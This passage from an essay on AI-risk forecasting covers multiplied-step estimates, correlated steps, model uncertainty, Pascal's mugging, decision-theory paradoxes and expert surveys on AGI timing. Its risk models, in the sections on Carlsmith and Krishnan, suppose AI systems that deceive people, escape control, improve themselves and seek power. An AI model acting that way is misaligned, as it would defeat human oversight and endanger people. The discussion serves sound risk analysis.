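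The multiplication still works if each step is conditional on the ones before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

In the example, the first step has a probability of 55%, the second 59% given the first, and the third 65% given the first two. The ninth step has a probability of 98% given the first eight. Eight steps in a row would be so surprising in the ordinary case that anyone who saw them should be about 97% confident that they were seeing the extreme system.

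A definition of AGI with no upper limit provides this kind of common cause. An AI that can do anything can act in the world, deceive people, escape control and improve itself, so the forecaster doesn't need separate evidence for each of these steps. The definition doesn't settle the AI's goals, because ability doesn't determine morality. If the chance of an alien morality remains 50% even for the extreme system, the total in the top row falls from 10% to 5%, which is still more than twenty times the figure for independent steps.

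Almost all of the estimate now comes from the 10%, and changing the nine original numbers makes little difference. Krishnan avoids this by ruling out extreme systems. That keeps the calculation manageable, but the result covers only the risk from moderately capable AI. Comparing it with an estimate that includes extreme systems is another case of the moving bar. Anyone who wants to include extreme systems should say what those systems could do and why the steps would follow. Literally unlimited ability is impossible, so the 10% has to refer to something weaker, which might fail at some of the steps.

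An average can also hide how different the cases are. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI but stresses that "means are misleading" when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. In the example above, the average is 10%, but the steps are certain to hold in one kind of future and have a 0.2% chance of holding in the other. Someone who has to decide before knowing which future is coming should still use the average, but researchers could learn a lot by finding out which one they are in.

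### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. Trump had survived four of them by the time Yudkowsky criticised the forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Prediction markets then gave Trump a 74% chance of the nomination, whereas Silver's method would have given him 25%, with two stages left at 50% each. Trump later won the nomination.

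Yudkowsky thinks people can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough stages. They often forget to make each stage conditional on the earlier ones, and even those who remember find it hard to imagine how much those earlier stages would change their views. Someone who supposes Trump has won four stages may still picture the weak candidate they started with, even though a candidate who had won four would be strong. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities for each stage because 98% sounds overconfident.

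This last habit matters more as the list gets longer. Assigning 95% to each of two dozen steps gives an overall probability of only 29%. An overall probability of 90% would require about 99.6% for each step. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* treats the need for such extreme-looking numbers as a sign that the steps aren't really independent.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought "fallacy" was the wrong word. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Others complained that the label lets critics dismiss an estimate without saying which number is wrong. Yudkowsky had done something close to this with Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later.

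A commenter then supplied the missing argument. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become a big and successful industry, which would also be better at developing ways to revive people. So success at the early steps should raise the estimates for the later ones. This is a proper objection because the commenter named a cause and identified which estimates it affects.

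Krishnan isn't very worried about the fallacy, replying in Strange Loop Canon that people who keep the other factors in mind will naturally adjust each estimate up or down. Krishnan worries more about the opposite mistake of collapsing all the factors into one and using "intelligence" to mean everything from solving problems to being uncontrollable. In replies to readers, Krishnan adds that engineers, doctors and financiers routinely multiply probabilities, and that anyone who thinks a factor depends on the others should set it to 100%.

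The reply successfully defends the method, but not the assumption that the factors are independent. Estimates made with the other factors in mind are conditional probabilities, which should often be high. For example, an AI that is already intelligent, agentic, uncontrollable and alien in its morality seems likely to be deceptive, so an average of 51% looks low for questions like this. But a dependent factor should be set to 100% only if it follows with certainty from the others.

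Krishnan is right, though, that collapsing everything into "intelligence" is dangerous. An unlimited definition of AGI does this. With a list of separate factors, people at least notice when they assume that a clever AI must also be deceptive or uncontrollable.

Multiplying steps can also make safety look almost impossible. One of Krishnan's readers listed six things that people would have to get right for humanity to survive, including recognising the problem, learning to control AI and stopping anyone else from building a dangerous one. If each has a 50% chance, humanity's chance of survival is below 2%. Krishnan objected that the conditions overlapped and left out possibilities. Critics had said much the same about the Strange equation. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* similarly challenges pessimists who argue that two dozen things will change as AI becomes dangerous, and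 that at least one of the changes will almost certainly be fatal.

Carlsmith tried to guard against these problems by restating the argument with three premises instead of six. Their probabilities are 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product is again about 5%. Carlsmith also wrote versions that estimate the probability of avoiding catastrophe, which came to about 95%. The agreement is only partly reassuring, since Carlsmith made the numbers consistent on purpose and admits to being used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Carlsmith also warns that in a shorter list, a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to happen.

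### Routes that the list leaves out

Multiplying the steps gives the probability of one path to catastrophe. If a catastrophe can happen in other ways, the total risk is higher, even if every number in the product is correct. Carlsmith therefore calls the estimate a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate also leaves out AI that gives too much power to the wrong people.

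Krishnan's equation has more gaps of this kind. It counts only a unique AI, but several AIs could do enormous damage together. It also requires the AI to improve itself, but one that never did might still be capable enough. Each unnecessary factor at 50% halves the estimate. This fault is separate from ignoring correlations, because a person who enters a perfect conditional probability for every factor will still underestimate the risk if some of the factors aren't needed.

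*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* takes both objections into account. Its steps are general enough to cover many designs, and its later probabilities assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. For instance, the paper predicts that in a world close to AGI, chip factories would be built much faster and war would be more likely.

But some of the estimate's steps can make up for one another. Very efficient algorithms would need fewer chips, and very capable AI could manage with clumsier robots. Multiplying the steps ignores this if each one has to meet a fixed threshold. If you roll five dice, for example, the chance that every die shows at least a four is 1 in 32, but the chance that the total is above average is 1 in 2. If AGI depends on something like the total, requiring every step to meet its own threshold is much too strict.

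*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that AI has many possible routes to surpassing human scientists. Speed, mathematical ability, or running on more hardware might each be enough. AI would have to lack all of these advantages to stay level with people long enough for humanity to adapt. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40%.

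A common cause raises the probability that every step in a list holds, but it lowers the probability that at least one of several routes works. If all ten routes depend on the same breakthrough, they may succeed or fail together, and the chance that any succeeds could be as low as 5%. Pessimists who list many routes therefore have to consider correlation as carefully as optimists who list many steps.

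### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Even with good conditional probabilities and a complete list of routes, a forecaster may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how this affects very low estimates. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the analysis is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

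A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory that did not include radioactive heating. In 1954 American scientists left one reaction out of their model of a nuclear test, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

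One of their examples is a safety study for a particle accelerator in the United States. The study put the chance of producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, far higher than the risk the study reported. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger was greater.

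Suppose an analysis of AI risk has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it is. The overall risk is then at least 0.1%, however small the analysis makes it. Allowing for this error barely changes Carlsmith's 5%, but it raises Krishnan's 0.2458% to 0.34%. And 1% is a low estimate of the chance of error in nine guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet. If the chance is 20%, Krishnan's figure becomes 2.2%, and less than a tenth of that comes from the nine factors.

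Correcting for doubt about an argument also moderates extremely high estimates of risk. If an argument for a 99% risk has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 30% in that case, the overall estimate is about 92%.

P(X | not A) is hard to estimate because it is the risk in a situation that the analyst has by definition misunderstood. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it. They also deny that their argument makes everything look dangerous. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to. A better analysis can also lower the floor on the risk estimate by adding a second, independent argument. A later study of black holes at CERN's accelerator argued that they would evaporate, and then that they would be harmless even if they didn't.

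### Chau's case against floors

In *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, Brian Chau objects to giving unprecedented disasters a minimum probability of 1% or 5%. Chau argues that small systems may often have such floors, but that probabilities in large systems tend towards 0 or 1. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. Similarly, some properties of large random networks go from almost impossible to almost certain over a narrow range of conditions. Chau also points to earlier industrial and scientific revolutions, which slowed down long before they led to anything like superintelligence.

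Defenders of probability floors reply that the judgment of one person reasoning about the large system is never reliable enough to support a tiny probability. Chau answers that the mere possibility of being wrong is an argument better suited to theology than to machine learning, and that a well-supported model should stand until someone finds contrary evidence or a definite flaw.

The coin example is awkward for Chau's side because it gives such small probabilities only if the tosses are independent and the coins are fair. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the coins are double-headed, the chance of 20 heads is about 1 in 1,000 instead of one in a million. A common cause and a doubt about the model have the same effect here, and neither depends on theology. A tendency towards 0 or 1 also doesn't help much until somebody knows which of the two applies to AI.

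Chau makes a stronger point in asking where the floor comes from. The 0.1% estimate above requires arguments for both the 10% and the 1%, and reluctance to write down small numbers isn't an argument. A reader who puts the risk at a few percent replied to Chau by listing specific ways AI could go wrong, such as training that gives a powerful agent a goal incompatible with life, or someone building a destructive system on purpose. The reader adds up small probabilities for each, but isn't sure whether those probabilities reflect good arguments or just an unwillingness ever to say zero.

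## Pascal's mugging and the effect of unlimited stakes on small probabilities

Refusing to assign an event zero probability does no harm when little is at stake. Someone who puts the chance of a meteorite hitting their car at one in a billion will park in the same place as someone who puts it at one in a trillion. But when the stakes have no limit, an outcome so unlikely that anyone would normally ignore it can outweigh everything else in a decision. The best-known example is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

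### The mugger's offer

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the answer is no. The arrows are shorthand for writing enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

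The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky argues that the tiny probability doesn't offset the huge number of victims if, as in AIXI, each extra bit in the description of a hypothesis halves its probability. This is because a short description can specify a huge number. Adding an arrow to 3↑↑↑3 takes only a few bits, so it makes the story only a little less likely but increases the number of victims enormously. Yudkowsky imagines a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction hardly changes it.

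Most people would laugh and walk on. Yudkowsky worried that if an AI made all its decisions by calculating expected values, remote possibilities like this one would determine everything it did. He had no solution, but he would sooner doubt the calculation than pay the five dollars.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retells the story as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun tries to persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger would keep a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers to come back the next day with 2,000 times the money. Pascal refuses, because a promise that big is much harder to believe.

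The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that the powers are real and that the mugger would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 10^18 extra happy days for it. The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 days, minus the one day the money is worth. Pascal can't find a flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

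The mugger wins by naming the reward after Pascal has stated a probability. If Pascal had said 10^-30, the mugger could have offered 10^32 days. Pascal had a good answer to the first offer, that bigger promises are less believable, but he gave it up by stating a single probability for promises of every size.

Expected value reasoning has no built-in protection against Pascal's mugging. A 10^-20 chance of 10^40 units of value has an expected value of 10^20 units, the same as a guaranteed 10^20 units. If the prize rises to 10^41, the gamble has ten times the expected value of the guaranteed option. Yet someone who had taken such a gamble every second since the Big Bang would have had only about a 0.4% chance of ever winning.

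Pascal's original wager involved an infinite reward, and people often reply that there might be a different god who rewards only atheists. It is easy to argue that two infinite rewards cancel out. The mugger's offer is finite, so this reply works only if the possibilities on each side balance almost perfectly. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that they do, since refusing to pay might save people just as easily as kill them. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even a very slight tendency like that is enough to upset the balance when 3↑↑↑↑3 lives are at stake.

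In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky argues that Bostrom's reward is too small to show the real difficulty, since it's reasonable to put the chance that a stranger really has magic powers below 1 in 10^18. The difficulty is that the possible stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink, so each wilder story adds more to the expected value than the one before, and the total never converges.

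### A game with no expected value

An expected value can also fail to exist when every payoff is finite and nobody is lying. In the St Petersburg game, for example, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n units of value if that happens on toss n. Each outcome adds 1 to the expected value, because a 1/2 chance of 2 is worth 1, a 1/4 chance of 4 is worth 1, and so on. The expected value is therefore infinite, though the player has a 75% chance of winning no more than 4.

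In *Vexing expectations*, Nover and Hájek (2004) changed the payoffs to make the Pasadena game. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n when n is odd and pays 2^n/n when n is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

In this order, the last column adds up to about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). But if each positive number is followed by two negative ones, as in 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 and so on, the same numbers add up to half as much. A theorem by Bernhard Riemann shows that they can be reordered to give any total, including plus or minus infinity.

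Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards that someone drops and picks up in a different order. Reordering the cards doesn't change the game, so no order is better than another for calculating its true value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* also describes the Altadena game, which pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game in every outcome. The Altadena game is obviously better, but comparing expected values can't show this because neither game has one.

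The Pasadena game raises a different problem from the mugging, because expected value doesn't determine what to do in it. In the mugging, maximizing expected value clearly requires Pascal to hand over the wallet, and the problem is that this seems absurd.

Any plan with even a tiny chance of leading to a Pasadena game has no expected value either. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that this may affect every real choice. One possible reason is that someone in the distant future might play a Pasadena game with lives at stake. Wilkinson isn't fully convinced by this argument, since people may know enough to rule such a game out, and finds it more compelling to model how life might grow and spread after the point where present evidence runs out. If the total value of the future has a similarly badly behaved distribution, then under ordinary expected value theory no action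 is ever better than any other.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposes a repair based on the fact that a player's average winnings over a large enough fixed number of Pasadena games will almost certainly be close to 0.69 per game. This helps when a game is played many times, but humanity has only one future. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory with stronger rules for comparing such prospects, and thinks this could rescue the theory.

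### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every alternative to expected value also has a serious drawback. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but has a 0.1% chance of not working. The person accepts, and the devil keeps offering swaps on the same terms. Each swap multiplies the number of years by 10 and the probability that the ticket works by 0.999.

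| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

After 50,000 trades the person predictably dies that night, even though each trade looked worthwhile and multiplied the expected number of years by almost ten.

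There are only three kinds of theory about such choices:

- A theory is reckless if a tiny chance of something good enough is always better than a sure thing. This has to hold however good the sure thing is and however tiny the chance, as long as the chance isn't zero.
- A theory is timid if there are cases in which no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
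- A theory is intransitive if it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

There is no fourth kind because any theory that isn't timid must be either reckless or non-transitive. If a theory isn't timid, a big enough increase in the payoff more than makes up for a slight drop in probability. So for any certain payoff, there is a better prospect with a probability of 99.9%, then a still better one with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. About 48,000 such steps bring the probability down to 1 in 10^21, and more steps can bring it as close to zero as anyone likes. If the theory is transitive, the last prospect is better than the certain payoff, which makes the theory reckless.

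The proof doesn't use expected value, so rejecting expected value alone doesn't avoid its conclusion. Someone who stops after 1,000 trades is timid, because the next trade offers ten times as many years for a 0.1% reduction in the chance of getting them. Someone who likes every trade but prefers the first ticket to the last is intransitive, and the devil could charge them a small fee to swap the last ticket for the first and then start again. Beckstead and Thomas focus mostly on the problems with timidity and recklessness rather than intransitivity.

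Recklessness has another problem besides vulnerability to Pascal's mugging. If a tiny chance of a huge finite reward is better than any sure thing, then a tiny chance of an infinite reward must be too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible, and who can either build a utopia or spend their resources looking for a way to create infinite value. Reckless descendants would probably keep looking, even as they became more certain that they would find nothing.

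### Ways to refuse the mugger

One way to refuse the mugger is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér suggested something similar for money, arguing that twenty million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than ten million. If no outcome can be worth more than a million happy days, Pascal's 10^-16 chance is worth at most 10^-10 of a day, or about nine millionths of a second, whatever the mugger promises.

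Such a limit makes a theory timid, and can lead to strange choices. Suppose the value of 10^10 happy years is already very close to the limit, and there are two tickets whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Under such a theory, the first ticket may be better, because the extra second of misery can matter more than the extra happy years.

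A limit on the total value of the world also makes the value of good deeds here depend on distant events. If enough happy people lived in distant galaxies long ago, the world's value is already near its limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas reasonably find this hard to believe. A limit seems more plausible for the value one person gets from money than for the value of saving lives. It is least plausible for suffering, since another year of agony is no less bad because there have been many others.

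Another way to refuse is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, because that is roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within the next day, and a healthy man of that age doesn't worry about it. But the fact that people ignore a risk doesn't show that they should. The rule also fails for a shuffled pack of cards. Every possible order has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, so someone who ignored every outcome below the cut-off would have to ignore all of them.

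Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by applying it to the best and worst extremes of what might happen, and using those extremes only to break ties. This solves the problem with the cards, but not the problem with the cut-off. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the cut-off would never be better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The rule also still allows bets that look reckless when their probability is just above the cut-off.

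The rule's result also depends on how one divides up a risk. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2023) estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million chance of injury. Buffon's cut-off would allow someone to ignore this risk at every crossing. But someone who crossed a road this way once a day for fifty years would have about a 14% chance of injury.

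The philosopher Nicholas Smith answers that the cut-off can vary from one decision to another, so nobody has to ignore half a million one-in-a-million risks at once. But Smith argues only that people are allowed to ignore tiny probabilities, so someone who took them into account could still pay the mugger without breaking the rule.

A third response is to lower a claim's starting probability in proportion to the number of people it would let someone affect. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and credits the idea to the economist Robin Hanson. If the fate of N people depends on a single person, at most one person in N can be in that position, so the chance of being that person starts out at roughly 1/N. A promise to save N people is then worth about one life, no matter how large N is. Only evidence can raise that value. Evidence that makes the claim a million times more likely raises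 it to about a million lives, again regardless of N.

Pascal's first refusal rests on this principle, which fits how sensible people treat extravagant promises but makes some claims impossible to believe. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger promises to save a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) and, when the other person refuses, opens a burning hole in the sky. The other person still has to refuse, because overcoming a penalty that large would take more evidence than a human brain could ever receive. Later a colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. The same person has to reject these too, because they imply that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants.

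The penalty is manageable for stakes the size of the known universe. Yudkowsky very roughly estimates that the matter within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life. The 100 billion or so people who have ever lived would have about a 10^-68 chance of finding themselves responsible for a future that large. Overcoming those odds would take about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain around a million bits a second. Yudkowsky isn't happy with the penalty but can't see a better candidate. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* also defends penalising vast claims as the most promising way to justify keeping the wallet, but accepts that it won't prevent every long-shot gamble.

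The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, replies to Beckstead and Thomas that decision theory is a tool that breaks when values are huge, and that people managed without it for most of history. Most people would set it aside if they met Pascal's mugger. But they would have to judge when the tool has broken, and they could easily decide that it has whenever they find the answer inconvenient.

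Of these responses, the leverage penalty seems to have the least serious drawbacks, because its worst results involve numbers that are unlikely to come up outside philosophy, while a cut-off can go wrong in everyday situations such as a walk to the shops.

### Whether AI risk is a mugging

Some critics think arguments for reducing existential risk are a kind of Pascal's mugging. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub asks for a pint of beer. The mugger needs no magic powers, only plausible facts about how much humanity could achieve and the extremely small but real chance that an everyday action will affect the future. Suppose the future could contain 10^30 people. Reducing the chance of extinction by 10^-20 would then save 10^10 lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. If buying a stranger a pint could reduce the risk by that much, it would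 be worth more than curing every disease.

People who work on AI risk usually reply that their probabilities are far higher than that. Carlsmith's estimate rose to more than 10%, and even Krishnan's equation gives about 1 in 400. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky writes that Pascal's wager fails because of its low probability, not its high stakes. People who live when the whole future depends on their actions should expect to find plenty of ways to help that have more than a tiny chance of working, so they have no reason to pursue ones with only a tiny chance.

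Lewis argues that even much smaller risks wouldn't count as a mugging, because people routinely take precautions against risks of about one in a million:

- A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and such a failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for it in simulators and plan for it before take-off.
- Buildings may collapse at a rate of about one per million years of use, and inspectors still check them.
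- An asteroid big enough to end civilisation hits the Earth with a probability of perhaps one in a million to one in ten million per century, and astronomers still look for one.

Nobody considers these pilots, inspectors and astronomers victims of Pascal's mugging. Lewis claims only that a person who puts AI risk at 1 in 1,000 can't dismiss it as Pascalian, not that the same reasoning works at 10^-60. That person could still decide that money for reducing AI risk would do more good elsewhere.

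The comparison has two weak points. Many everyday precautions take little effort, such as a pilot's briefing of a few minutes, whereas someone who moves into AI safety may give up a different career. Aviation risk estimates also draw on data from millions of flights, while those for AI rest mostly on judgement. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand deserves less weight in a close decision, even if it is much larger than one in a million.

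In April 2026 Elliott Thornley argued that both sides should have been looking at the probability that paying the mugger makes a difference, rather than the probability of catastrophe. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (p(doom) is a common nickname for the probability of an AI catastrophe) describes a coin that God will toss at the end of time. Heads sends everyone to heaven and tails sends everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

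This is correct, and it weakens the reply that AI catastrophe is fairly likely. Someone who accepts a 10% risk can still doubt that their own work would change it. Thornley thinks it often could, because most readers are at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. But many people are that close to a president and few of them have ever changed a policy, so the connection shows that influence is possible but is little evidence of how likely it is.

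Thornley's readers had better arguments. Some pointed out that the question is often what governments should do, and governments can plausibly change the risk a lot. Others argued that small contributions add up. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, an average of one in a million each. If they all gave up because one in a million is too small to bother with, the full percentage point would be lost, just as small risks add up for someone who ignores the traffic at every kerb.

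The argument depends on the 10,000 people achieving something together, and adding up their individual chances can't guarantee that. Some safety work may also make things worse, for example by helping companies build more capable systems sooner, so what matters is the chance of helping minus the chance of harming. The critics would be right to call the work Pascalian if that difference were 10^-20 even for the whole field, but if it is anywhere near one percentage point, the work is no more Pascalian than inspecting bridges.

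### Unlimited stakes without unlimited ability

Much of the dispute disappears if we count only people who are already alive. There are about 8 billion of them, so extinction would be an enormous but bounded loss. A 10^-20 chance of preventing it is worth less than a billionth of a life, which is too little for a mugger to exploit. But reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, or 8,000 for each of the 10,000 people in the example. The case for working on AI safety therefore doesn't need unlimited stakes if the work has a reasonable chance of success.

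The stakes become vast when people also count everyone who might live later. Counting them adds another probability to the calculation, since a future with 10^30 people may never happen even if humanity survives this century. It also makes any permanent loss far worse than a temporary one, whatever the cause. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would prevent as many future lives as an AGI that did the same.

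An agent can also have unlimited ability but limited stakes. AIXI has unlimited computing power, but its total reward can never exceed 1, so a mugger who offered it a 10^-16 chance of anything would be offering at most 10^-16 in expected reward. An agent with a bounded goal could still do great harm while pursuing it, but it wouldn't be vulnerable to Pascal's mugging.

This affects the fourth step of the argument against endpoint definitions, in which tiny probabilities dominate decisions once the stakes are unlimited. The step is sound for anyone who accepts expected value and puts no limit on the value of the future. But adding an upper limit to the definition of AGI wouldn't change that value, so tiny probabilities would still dominate. Critics who want to prevent this need to object to how people value the future or handle small probabilities, and both objections apply equally to asteroids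 and pandemics.

Ability and stakes aren't completely separate, because Yudkowsky's figure of 10^80 centuries of life depends on an intelligence explosion going well and producing technology that can use whole galaxies. Someone who doubts that any technology could do this should expect a much smaller future, though still a large one. If humanity never left the Earth and stayed at 8 billion people with 80-year lives for another billion years, about 10^17 more people would live. A one-in-a-billion chance of making that future possible would be worth 100 million lives in expectation, even if nobody ever built an AGI.

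## Expert surveys and the Microsoft–OpenAI contract as attempts to date AGI

Anyone predicting when AGI will arrive has to define it first. Researchers have asked thousands of people when they expect advanced AI, and differently worded questions produced answers decades apart. Microsoft and OpenAI had more at stake in the wording, because a contract between them made rights to valuable technology depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI.

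### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of the people contacted took part.

The researchers asked in two ways when machines would overtake people. The first question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called high-level machine intelligence. The second was when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which they called full automation of labour. In both versions, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human matters in itself.

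Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. (If one person gives a 90% chance by 2050 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, though neither of them thinks the odds are even.)

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
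| 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the survey's estimate for it was 69 years later. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, respondents were assigned questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

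*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of 352 researchers, put full automation 122 years away, and this was also far later than its forecast for machines that could do every task. The gap between the two forecasts was more than sixty years in all three surveys in the series.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of occupations as physical and tasks as mental, or may have taken full automation to mean that employers had actually replaced everyone. Respondents also had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, before they estimated a date for full automation.

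Naming the last job probably made a difference, because the hardest case sets the date when a definition contains the word "every". If you ask people when they will have read every book in the house, they may say "by Christmas" until they remember the encyclopaedia. (The most popular category for the last job was computing and mathematics, where AI has since made some of its fastest progress.)

Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the predicted date 69 years later, a much larger change than the one between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period, and the predicted date for machines that could do every task moved 13 years earlier.

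### Effects that a better definition would not remove

Answers also changed when the definition stayed the same. Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years ("When will there be a 50% chance?"), and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). For machines that could do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally in the published date.

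Even the 34-year figure was lower than the 2022 survey's combined figure of 37 years, so researchers' expectations really had changed. Repeating a survey with the same wording can show such a change even if none of its dates is very reliable.

The questions about extinction produced another odd result. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A different group, asked only about cases where this happened because people couldn't control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total. The medians exaggerate the problem a little, since people like round numbers and a median can easily jump from 5% to 10%. But the means were also in the wrong order, at 16.2% for the broad question and 19.4% for the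 narrow one.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect. Ezra Karger, its research director, describes the experiment in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These fell between the answers of experts and those of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

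The institute then gave the same people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI. The estimate for AI shrank by a factor of 600,000, although nobody had learned anything new about AI.

A 2% risk would make AI far more dangerous than the one-in-a-million risks that pilots and building inspectors routinely guard against, while a risk of 1 in 30 million would make it much less dangerous. A government that relied on this survey could therefore justify almost any policy by choosing the format.

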